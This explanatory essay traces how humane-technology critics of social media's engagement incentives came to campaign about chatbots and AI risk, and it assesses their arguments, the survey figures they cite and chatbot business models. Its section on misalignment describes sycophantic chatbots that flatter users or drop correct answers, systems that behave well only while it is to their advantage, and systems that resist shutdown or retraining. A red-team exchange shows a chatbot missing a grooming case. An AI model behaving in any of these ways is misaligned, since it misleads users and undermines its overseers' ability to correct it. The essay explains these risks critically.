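# How critics of the social media attention economy reshaped debates about AI risk

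## What was the case against the attention economy, and what does misalignment mean?

The attention economy is a market in which companies earn money by capturing and holding people's attention, usually to sell advertising. During the 2010s, critics, many of them former technology workers, argued that this market harms users. These humane-technology advocates wanted products to put users' well-being ahead of engagement (measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or days returned). From 2023 they made much the same argument about chatbots that run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

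Long before chatbots were popular, researchers were already worried that an AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend and might escape their control. They called the first problem misalignment. The campaigners and the researchers began with different concerns and blamed different things, and for years they had little to do with each other.

### The case against the attention economy

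The economist Herbert Simon set out the premise before the web existed, in a 1971 essay on information overload that the blog Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces in long extracts. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information likewise consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is poor in attention. Readers therefore bear most of the cost of information. Simon told friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them once they counted the time they spent reading it. He was thinking mainly about managers and their reports, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

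Later critics focused on the companies that sell attention and their motive for doing so. In Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017), Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who became the best known of these critics, advised people to ignore mission statements and judge a company's goals by what it is beholden to. Large social networks are beholden to advertisers. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, about 98%, came from advertising. Meta showed 12% more ads than the year before at an average price 9% higher, which together account for the 22% growth in its advertising revenue. A company can show more ads by finding new users, showing ads more often, or keeping each user on the app for longer, and the critics object to the last of these.

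The ranking algorithm does much of that work by deciding which posts a user sees first. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why these algorithms aim at engagement. Managers may care about revenue, or about whether users are happy and keep coming back. But nobody can trace how a single post affects whether a user is still around next year, so the algorithm can't use those goals to pick the next post. Clicks, likes and viewing time can be measured immediately for every post, so the algorithm estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate and puts those with the highest estimates near the top.

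X, formerly Twitter, published its feed code in January 2026, and the trade publication PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* sets out the arithmetic. For each post a model estimates the probability of 15 different actions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. The program then combines the probabilities into a weighted score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

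Which posts rank highest depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A pleasant holiday photo with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A provocative post with a 2% chance of each scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, so it ranks higher even though fewer people like it.

Real feeds are less crude than this. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes over 100 prediction models behind Facebook's feed, some of which predict how people would answer a survey asking whether a post was worth their time. Meta says it wants the app to be valuable to people over the long term, but most of the predictions it lists are about clicks, comments, shares and viewing time.

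The critics also objected to the design around the feed, above all to variable rewards, which arrive unpredictably. Harris (2013), in *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users’ Attention*, compared refreshing an inbox to pulling the lever of a slot machine. Usually there is nothing and sometimes there is something good, and he argued that people find this harder to give up than a predictable reward. He later told PBS that Twitter's delay of two or three seconds before showing new notifications worked the same way, though this was his own interpretation. Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a 2014 handbook for product designers, taught variable rewards as one of four steps towards a habit-forming product, along with a trigger, an action and a commitment. Fortune's *A tale of two books* (2020) calls it a huge hit in Silicon Valley and reports Eyal's defence that he wanted to help companies build good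 habits such as exercise.

The claim about competition makes this a critique of an economy, and not just of bad designs. Harris wrote in 2013 that successful products compete by exploiting human weaknesses, so a company that stops doing it gives up growth. Suppose two video services both start the next video automatically, and one drops the feature. Its users stop watching earlier in the evening, some of them switch to the rival, and advertisers move to where people spend more time. Its managers then have to restore the feature or explain themselves to shareholders, even if nobody involved is especially greedy. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019, Harris called this a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". He traced it from endless scrolling, through likes and follower counts that hook people on attention from one another, to algorithms that predict which video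 will keep a particular person watching.

The argument holds only if compelling design wins time from rivals and users would rather have kept that time. Without the second condition, companies are just competing to please people. On the first, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites Twitter's own randomised experiments, in which people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed.

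Their study bears on the second point. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked whether the person wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, people rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's picks 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those picks expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations more). So what drew engagement differed from what people said they wanted for political tweets, but not for the feed as a whole. This supports a narrower claim than the one critics usually made.

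Asking people what they want did not fully solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated wishes, the feed showed less partisanship and hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Narayanan's general caution applies here. He thinks many of the problems people blame on algorithms, or on human nature, come from the two acting on each other.

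### From a slide deck to *The Social Dilemma*

Harris joined Google in 2011, when it bought his start-up. His 2013 slides, which spread widely among the staff, listed five weaknesses that design can exploit. People misjudge how long a thing will take, chase unpredictable rewards, fear missing out, act on impulse when nothing slows them down, and choose badly under stress. He suggested a gentler design for each. He appealed to his colleagues' consciences and was hopeful, writing that Google had "fortunate incentives" because its main business was answering people's searches and letting them get on with their lives.

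The slides gave rise to Time Well Spent, a campaign to judge technology by what it adds to people's lives instead of by the hours they spend on it. Harris left Google at the end of 2015. In 2018, he and the technologists Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that carried on the campaign. Companies responded quickly, at least in words. Mark Zuckerberg announced that year that he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent", and Google and Apple added tools that show people how long they use their phones. At the Senate's 2019 hearing, a Google director of user experience described the company's work on digital well-being (Stanphill, 2019, *Testimony of Maggie Stanphill*). These moves are weak evidence against the idea that competition prevents companies from showing any restraint, because a company can offer a tool for counting hours and still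 rank its feed by engagement.

By the time of that hearing, Harris no longer relied on appeals to conscience. He told the senators that he had tried to change Google from inside and failed because companies lack the right incentive to change. He proposed a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of a doctor or lawyer to act in the client's interest, arguing that platforms know at least as much about people's weak points as they do. He also grouped addiction, polarisation, false news and teenage depression as "human downgrading" and attributed them all to one cause. The breadth of this claim made his case memorable but also easier to attack. Researchers still dispute, for example, whether social media harms teenagers.

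*The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary in which all three founders appeared, brought the argument to 38 million households in its first month in 2020. By 2022 the Center had a popular podcast and an online course for technologists with about 10,000 participants. It turned to AI in 2023 with a talk called *The AI Dilemma*.

### What misalignment means

An AI system is misaligned when the goal it in effect pursues differs from the one its developers had in mind. YouTube offers a simple example, though few people would have used the word at the time. Suppose the aim was to recommend videos that people would be glad to have found. No program can measure gladness, so until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Misleading and often sexualised preview pictures then spread across the site, as Narayanan recounts in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, because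 pictures that attracted clicks got their videos recommended regardless of quality. YouTube switched to predicted watch time, which penalises videos that people quickly abandon but still doesn't distinguish time viewers are glad they spent from time they regret. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

YouTube's program did what its engineers asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing. A badly chosen goal like this is the easiest form of misalignment to understand. It can also be fairly easy to correct, since people can read the goal, see the mistake and write a better one.

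A goal that a system has picked up in training is harder to notice. Developers of modern AI systems mostly don't write the goals by hand. They choose a score, and a training process adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until the score improves. Different tendencies can earn the same score. Suppose a program learns a video game in which the prize is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. "Go to the prize" and "go right" earn the same score, so nobody can tell which one the program has learned until someone moves the prize. The developers rewarded what they wanted and may still have got something else. The problem is more serious with more capable systems, because a system that values good behavior for its own sake and one that behaves well only while it is to its advantage could look the same throughout training.

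Loss of human control is a separate problem, in which people can no longer correct a system that has gone wrong. When YouTube's engineers saw the clickbait, they changed the program's target, and the program had no way to stop them. AI safety researchers worry about systems capable enough to resist such changes. They argue that whatever a system's goal, malicious or not, it will usually achieve less of it if people switch it off or retrain it, so a system that plans well enough has a reason to prevent both. Sceptics reply that this assumes a machine with stable, long-range goals, and that training may not produce one. A system can also be misaligned and still easy to switch off, as most misaligned systems have been.

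Chatbots get much of their manner from preference training, which adjusts a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. In the standard version, developers have the model write two answers to the same question and ask a person which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They use the rating as a proxy for the quality of an answer, much as video platforms used clicks as a proxy for the quality of a video.

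Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A chatbot may praise a weak business plan for its boldness, or apologize and switch to a wrong answer when a user objects to a correct one. Preference training can cause this without anyone intending it. If raters choose the more agreeable answer even slightly too often, the reward model scores agreement more highly, and further training makes the chatbot agree more. An AI safety researcher would call this a small case of misalignment, while a critic of social media would ask whether the flattery brings customers back.

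### The two framings

Those two reactions come from two views of AI risk. In the incentive framing, AI causes harm mainly because markets reward companies for engagement, speed and market share. In the misalignment framing, AI is dangerous mainly because a system may pursue goals its developers did not intend and may escape their control.

| | Incentive framing | Misalignment framing |
|---|---|---|
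| Who or what is at fault | Companies, and a market that punishes the ones that hold back | Training methods that cannot guarantee which goals a system ends up with |
| What the harm is | Dependence, manipulation and worse public debate, from products that work as their makers' business requires | Systems that act against their developers' intentions, at worst beyond anyone's power to stop them |
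| What the remedy is | Different incentives, through liability, legal duties to users or another business model | Better ways to set, check and correct a system's goals, and restraint in building powerful systems until those exist |

Critics of the attention economy and AI safety researchers both use the word "misaligned", but they mean different things by it. Center for Humane Technology's *The CHT Perspective* uses "misaligned incentives" to describe companies whose profits conflict with the good of society. AI safety researchers usually mean that an AI system has goals its developers didn't intend. A charity with no investors, advertisers or rivals could still train a system with dangerous goals, and incentives would do little to explain why. A chatbot that keeps lonely people typing until three in the morning, exactly as its owners want, isn't misaligned in the researchers' narrower sense.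 Their sense covers accidents, whereas Harris told the 2019 hearing that the harms of social media were happening "not by accident but by design", according to the transcript, Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024).

Harris combined the two ideas years before he campaigned about chatbots, in a Stanford talk titled *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech* (Stanford eCorner, 2017). He said people assume they could always pull the plug on a runaway AI, but that doing so would be like turning off the lights at Facebook, which is physically possible but ruled out in practice by the consequences. He also described corporations as robots that people had built to maximise profit and that have no choice but to do so, and he called the resulting conflict with human values "misalignment".

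## How did campaigners against social media come to speak about AI?

Tristan Harris traces the change to phone calls that he and Aza Raskin received from people inside the AI labs in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT (The Great Simplification, *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*, 2026). The callers said the race between the companies was out of control and asked for help raising the alarm. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris that The Singju Post transcribed, Tristan Harris says he first wondered why they needed him, since about a thousand people had already worked on AI safety and governance for a decade. He decided that those people's many policy papers had changed very little. He and Raskin interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI and turned the interviews into a talk.

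### *The AI Dilemma*

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin recorded their talk *The AI Dilemma* on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. According to The Singju Post's transcript, they built it on three rules. The first is that people who invent a technology uncover new responsibilities, as when mass-produced cameras led the lawyer Louis Brandeis to work out a right to privacy. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers don't coordinate, because none of them can stop it alone. Raskin said this was what *The Social Dilemma* had really been about.

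The rules of 2023 repeat Harris's old claims about competition but no longer mention attention. When the claims were about companies competing for people's time, they at least explained what kind of harm to expect, namely products that people find hard to put down. The newer rules cover any powerful technology, including AI, but don't predict what the harm will be.

Harris and Raskin argued that social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, since a program picks the next video each time someone swipes on TikTok. They called this "curation AI" and blamed it for harms including addiction, polarisation, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. Generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures, was the second contact, or "creation AI". Above all, they wanted rules for AI before it became as "entangled" with society as social media had. By the time people saw the harms of social media,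 teenagers' friendships, journalism and elections all depended on it, and regulating it had become very hard.

Social media and AI differ in how they cause harm, which weakens the analogy. The critics argue that a feed harms people because it maximises engagement, but Harris conceded in the talk that the new models were "not even optimizing for anything particularly". The harms he listed (automated hacking, blackmail, scams, personalised propaganda) come from people misusing a capable tool, and from companies releasing it before anyone knows what it can do. In both cases, though, companies are rushing to compete. By his figures, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months.

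He also changed his account of social media. In 2019 he had told senators that its harms were by design. Now he said that engineers had picked a target that looked harmless, that no one had intended the results, and that society still hadn't fixed social media's "misalignment problem". In a November 2025 podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he went further and called feeds "narrow, misaligned AIs". An AI safety researcher would describe YouTube's old pursuit of clicks in much the same way, and the description made social media look like a small, early case of what those researchers fear.

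As evidence of the hurry, they cited Snapchat, which had just added ChatGPT to its app as My AI, a contact pinned to the top of the user's chat list. Raskin posed as a child and told the chatbot that he had met a man 18 years older on Snapchat, that the man was taking him out of state on a surprise trip over his 13th birthday, and that they planned to have sex for the first time. The chatbot said the trip sounded fun and, in the exchange they showed, never raised the man's age. It advised him to wait until he was ready and to practise safe sex, then suggested candles or music.

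A single conversation, typed by someone looking for a failure, can't show how often My AI gave such answers. It does show that Snapchat, which had many teenage users, had released a chatbot that could miss an obvious case of grooming. That is evidence of haste, the most important charge in the talk, but nothing in the exchange suggests that the chatbot was designed to keep a child typing.

Harris and Raskin asked companies to slow the public release of large models while research went on. Companies would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. They would also check who their customers were and pay for the damage if a model leaked. Harris and Raskin answered the objection that China would then win by saying that Chinese labs were following American ones, partly by using openly available models, so fewer releases would slow them down too.

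### Do half of AI researchers fear extinction?

Near the start of the talk, and again near the end, Harris said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because we can't control AI. He asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. It was an odd figure to lean on, because he and Raskin also told the audience that they hadn't come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at nearly all mental work.)

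The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied, some only in part. Three of the survey's questions were about extinction. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, reports how many people answered two of them, and Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) reports how many answered the third.

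| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 162 | 10% |
| Chance that AI advances of any kind cause the same | 149 | 5% |
| Chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 559 | 5% |

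Harris quoted the top row, where 81 of the 162 gave 10% or more. The survey software put most questions to a random share of respondents, so the rest never had the chance to answer this one, as Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Sundin's objection that only 4% of the people contacted answered the question is therefore misleading, as is the 3% figure in The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023). A random sample of 162 is small but usable. Its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so "half" could mean anything from 42% to 58% of the people willing to reply.

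The relevant response rate is 17%, and the people who ignored the email may think differently from those who answered. Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 replies. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, remained unpersuaded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculates that such surveys attract junior people and those eager to be heard. She also points to the leading AI ethics conferences, none of which is among the six publication venues Grace's team used in 2023.

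A stronger criticism is that Harris used the higher of two medians. The median answer was 10% when the question was about losing control of AI, and 5% when it was about AI in general. The first figure should be lower, since losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Harris also left out "disempowerment" and described conference authors who had replied to an email as "AI researchers". The 2023 survey again produced a median of 10% on one wording and 5% on the others. A fair summary, still alarming, would be that researchers at the main conferences typically put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5% to 10%.

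When the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the survey after a presentation, he answered, "Don't trust one survey." By The Daily Beast's account, he relied on it again weeks later in a *New York Times* essay written with Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The essay, published on 24 March (Fortune, 2023), repeated the image of the plane and credited the estimate to over 700 academics and researchers, roughly the number who answered any part of the survey.

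Sundin also attacks the plane analogy. He writes that nobody had built the machine in question or knew how to, so asking AI researchers about it was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. That was a fair point in 2023 but has become less so. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. This is one man's estimate, but he is closer to the engineers in the analogy than most of the conference authors were.

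### Panic, hype and criti-hype

Much of the early press was hostile. Steven Levy of *Wired*, who had seen the talk, titled his article "How to Start an AI Panic". The Daily Beast accused Harris and other critics of social media of turning to AI because AI safety researchers were now getting the headlines. The timing doesn't fit this accusation well. The Daily Beast places the talk a month after the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but the recording is older than the letter, and Harris had been comparing Facebook to a runaway AI since at least 2017.

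Weiss-Blatt makes a deeper objection in Techdirt, arguing that both *Dilemmas* turn software into a monster and then blame it for everything, regardless of what else is happening in a messy society. In the talk, Harris and Raskin did draw AI as a creature behind a friendly mask, and they named the new models "Gollems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life. Harris added that he wasn't saying these systems had minds or goals of their own, but the pictures made that caution easy to forget.

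Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech and whom Vice interviewed about AI, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and inflates a company's hype. The critic accepts the company's claims about what a product can do, but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recalls an earlier form of the argument, that nothing could appeal more to an advertiser than a machine able to persuade anyone of anything. The article says warnings about superintelligence similarly help OpenAI attract staff and investors. The essay *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies Vinsel's term to the open letter on pausing AI and to the newspapers that repeated its claims.

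Parts of the talk fit the description very well. Raskin imagined a program called AlphaPersuade that would play a game against itself, in which each side gets a secret topic and wins by getting the other to praise it. He said that existing technology made such a program possible and that it would become better at persuasion than any known human. But playing against itself would teach the program to persuade programs. A machine can learn Go alone because fixed rules determine who has won, but it has no comparable way to determine whether a person has changed her mind. The prediction that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which the side with more computing power would win, also fits the description.

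Other claims have held up. Raskin showed a model finding a flaw in an email server's code and writing a program to exploit it. By November 2025 Harris could cite AI systems that had found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. A warning can be true even if it helps a company's sales, so Vinsel's objection works only against claims that are false or unsupported, and critics have to make it one claim at a time.

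Writers on AI ethics objected to the choice of subject. An essay in Scientific American argued that the real threats were wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and stolen wages, and that talk of extinction was hype. The essay was responding to a later statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, but its complaint also applies to the talk, whose speakers mentioned bias and fairness mainly to say that they weren't discussing them. People who study AI risk had reasons to object too. Noah Giansiracusa, a computer scientist who writes on the subject, called the plane comparison "wildly misleading". Harris told the audience that there was "no research" on making AI systems behave well over the longer term, although only weeks earlier he had wondered about the thousand people working on AI safety.

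Raskin warned listeners that friends would call them crazy and ask to see the harm, and that it would feel as if the rest of the world were gaslighting them. He may have meant this kindly, but it also taught the audience to explain away later disagreement, which a campaign against manipulation should avoid doing.

The Center for Humane Technology credits its talk *The AI Dilemma* with 3.6 million views, briefings to governors and their offices, and encouragement for safety teams inside the companies. It also says the talk brought "the AI race" into mainstream conversation, though journalists had written for years about such a race between the United States and China. The talk's opponents provide the most useful evidence of its reach, since they had no wish to flatter it. Sundin wrote that the extinction figure gained momentum once Harris made it the main argument of his talk. The Daily Beast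 reported that over a hundred leaders in media, government, philanthropy and business attended the presentation in New York, and that Harris was invited to a Senate meeting on AI alongside Bill Gates and Elon Musk. These accounts confirm that the talk had reach, but neither shows that a governor or a safety team did anything differently as a result.

### From a race for intimacy to an attachment economy

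In 2023 Harris and Raskin spoke mostly about speed. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," Harris told the broadcaster Lester Holt that spring, in an interview excerpted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Video Link*. But in *The AI Dilemma* Harris also briefly said that companies that had fought over attention would now compete for "an intimate spot in your life", and he pointed to the company Replika, which sells a chatbot as a friend. Raskin called this a "race to intimacy", which the chatbot with the closest relationship to the user would win.

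Unlike hacking or scams, this danger follows directly from the old critique of social media, but it concerns users' affection rather than their scrolling. It became central to the campaign as reports accumulated of companion chatbots harming users, and as the Center for Humane Technology advised on the lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought in 2024 over her son's death. By January 2026 the campaign had a name for it, the "attachment economy". The Center's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) described a market that profits from people's capacity to bond, and credited the argument to Zak Stein, a researcher who studies psychological harm from AI.

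Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready* sets out Stein's reasoning. Attachment is the system that binds infants to their caregivers, and Stein holds that these early bonds become the pattern for later ones. He argues that while a product that captures attention takes someone's time, one that captures attachment changes whom they trust and who they become. He therefore worries less about the rare user who loses touch with reality than about "subclinical attachment disorders", his term for coming to prefer intimacy with machines without having a diagnosable illness. The remedies also differ, because he likens heavy scrolling to drug use, where cutting off the supply may help, and attachment to a chatbot to a bad relationship, which friends help a person leave by staying close and expecting grief.

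Stein also offers a hypothesis about psychosis. In conversation, people constantly guess what the other person feels and correct their guesses. He says a chatbot has no inner state to be right or wrong about, so hours of guessing could weaken a person's ability to check their beliefs against reality. He distinguishes chatbots from teddy bears, which also feel nothing, because a bear never tries to convince the child who loves it that it is real. This part of his theory is speculative. It relies on "mirror neurons", brain cells that he thinks do the guessing, and nobody has shown that chatbots disturb them.

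His evidence at the time was dozens of cases, including interviews and transcripts, and he and researchers at the University of North Carolina were inviting more people to come forward. Cases gathered this way can show how people experience the harm but not how common it is, so they don't support the claim that millions are quietly developing an unhealthy dependence. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the concern a "moral panic". A therapist who commented under the article raised a more interesting objection, that companion chatbots are a symptom of loneliness as well as something that worsens it. People were lonely before the chatbots arrived, the therapist wrote, and better product design won't provide what they were missing.

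Stein's own design rules are modest. An AI maths tutor should teach maths and stay out of a pupil's private life. Praise should come from people, though the software can prompt them to give it. A therapy program should rely on exercises rather than simulated affection. The machine should also be boring, or at least never more engaging than a person. The Center admits that companions built this way would be less profitable, and calls that a trade-off society needs to make.

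The new vocabulary fitted easily with worries about childhood. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a rise in teenage mental illness, appeared with Harris and Stein in a programme of panels at Davos in January 2026. One session covered "AI psychosis" and another covered making money from attachment. The Center's article on Stein ends by echoing Haidt's title, warning that the most anxious generation might be followed by the least secure.

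Harris was also making a broader argument that is in tension with this one. In the November 2025 podcast he said the companies "are not racing to provide a chatbot to users". He argued that they want AGI because whoever builds it first could dominate science, business and war, and that they consider lost jobs or stolen intellectual property minor by comparison. He said they work hardest on programming because they hope to automate AI research itself. If he is right, keeping lonely users attached is at most a secondary aim. Both accounts could hold if popular chatbots help fund the race to AGI, but then a law against manipulative companions would not address the race itself.

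### *The AI Doc*, the Roadmap and the Human Movement

In *The AI Dilemma*, Harris reminded the audience of *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983, and showed part of the debate broadcast after it. He believed the film had helped both superpowers see where they were heading. For AI, Raskin suggested a televised discussion between the heads of the major labs, safety experts and civic figures. Three years later, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary in which Harris and Raskin appear, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Raskin praises it for presenting AI's benefits as strongly as its dangers. Harris says it leaves open the question of how to steer AI.

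The Center for Humane Technology responded with *The AI Roadmap*, a report that proposes laws, design standards and changes in social norms under seven principles. *The AI Doc*, also from the Center, lists the principles, most of which had earlier origins.

| Principle of 2026 | Where the campaigners had been before |
|---|---|
| Build AI safely and openly, and test it before release | In 2023 they wanted makers to prove safety first |
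| Companies owe the public a duty of care | Harris proposed a doctor's or lawyer's duty for platforms in 2019 |
| Design for well-being, and don't imitate humans | Time Well Spent, then the "race to intimacy" |
| Don't automate away meaningful work | In 2023 they said they weren't talking about jobs |
| Protect rights, data and attention | The original case against the attention economy |
| Agree on international limits | In 2023 they cited nuclear treaties |
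| Balance the power that AI confers | In 2023 they objected to "five people at five companies" deciding |

On the podcast, Harris restated the programme as laws to prevent the bad futures shown in films. A "Prevent Her" law, named after the film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, would ban chatbots designed to seem human and would make companies liable for suicides. A "No HAL 9000" law would keep AI out of sensitive infrastructure unless someone could verify that people can control it. The second law belongs to the misalignment framing. The Center for AI Safety also appears among the film's allies.

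To win such laws, the Center launched the Human Movement, which asked Americans to press candidates on AI before the November 2026 midterm elections. Harris says the movement includes people who set their phones to greyscale, employees who threaten to resign, and countries that bar children from social media. Raskin adds the airline passenger who puts down a phone to smile at a baby. This broad definition may give people who feel powerless somewhere to start, but including things people were already doing makes the movement very hard to measure. Raskin's test for politicians, "Are you pro human? Are you pro machine?", is also hard to answer for someone who wants both strict rules for companion chatbots and faster AI research in medicine.

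Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Human* moves furthest from the original complaint about social media. It is the work of twelve experts, mostly from universities, who examined the question in April 2026, and it covers relationships, thinking, private mental life, identity and work. It calls for a ban on dangerous and deceptive human-like design, and for products that prompt people to think instead of thinking for them. Its central idea is friction, the effort and discomfort that in the panel's view give friendships and achievements their worth. Harris's 2013 slides had treated friction as a way to slow impulsive clicking, but this paper treats it as valuable in itself. The harm it describes no longer depends on holding anyone's attention. A chatbot that writes a student's essay in ten seconds does her thinking for her, even though it hardly engages her at all.

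## Do chatbot makers have the same incentive to hold attention?

Critics of social media argued that platforms earned money from advertising, so they measured clicks and viewing time and chose which posts to put first in a feed accordingly. For the argument to apply to chatbots, the way a company earns money has to affect what it measures and uses in training, and this has to affect what the chatbot writes. Any of these steps may not hold. For example, a company may profit from longer chats but not use chat length in training. A chatbot can also learn to flatter people even when its maker has nothing to gain from flattery.

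### What an extra hour of chat is worth

When someone scrolls for another hour, a social network spends very little and shows more ads. Another hour of chat costs a chatbot's maker more, because every word of every reply has to be computed on expensive chips. This is one reason free users run into limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presents ads partly as a way to offer the company's tools "with fewer usage limits". Whether the extra hour is profitable depends on who is paying and what they are paying for.

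| How the company gets paid | What an extra hour of chat does to its profit | What it gains most from |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Adds to it once ads earn more than the answers cost | Frequent visits, above all when people are choosing what to buy |
| Flat subscription | Reduces it | Customers who renew |
| Payment per use | Adds to it | Heavy use by customers who can afford the bill |
| Companion app with a flat fee | Reduces it that month, but may keep the customer for longer | Attachment |

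Suppose an answer costs one cent to produce and a subscriber pays $20 a month. Someone who asks for 500 answers a month leaves the company $15, while someone who asks for 3,000 costs it $10 more than they pay. The company therefore makes the most from subscribers who rarely use the service. But people cancel services they have stopped using, so the company also needs them to come back. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks, but watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It also said it hopes satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul".

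Advertising can make free users profitable. If each answer still costs one cent and each ad brings in six cents, putting an ad in one answer in ten earns an average of 0.6 cents per answer, a loss of 0.4 cents. Putting an ad in one answer in five earns an average of 1.2 cents, a profit of 0.2 cents. So a company can start with ads that cover only part of the cost of its free users, and later show more ads or charge more for them until those users are profitable and it wants them to stay. Without OpenAI's real figures, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT's free users are profitable.

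Companies that build products on a model usually pay its maker for the amount of text it handles. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for chatbots that serve people's long-term well-being, say such pricing rewards continued use even when a person would be better off with less. That is true for the model's maker, but the paying customer is often a business, which has good reason to drop a model whose long answers raise its bill. If a companion app pays for its model this way and charges users a flat fee, longer chats increase the app's costs while its supplier profits.

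Companion apps still come closest to social media in their incentive to hold attention. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula is done when it works, but a friendship has no such end point. A companion chatbot that people stop using has failed as a product, even if it cost little to run.

### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I'm not totally against ads", according to Digiday's history of how the company changed its mind about them. Six months later Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, published the principles that would govern ads in ChatGPT. Simo had earlier led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed.

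OpenAI planned to put labelled ads below answers for logged-in American adults who use the free version or Go, an $8 monthly plan, but not for those on more expensive plans. The company ruled out showing ads to users it believed to be under 18 or placing them near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. It also promised not to let advertising influence answers, not to sell conversations to advertisers, and to "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

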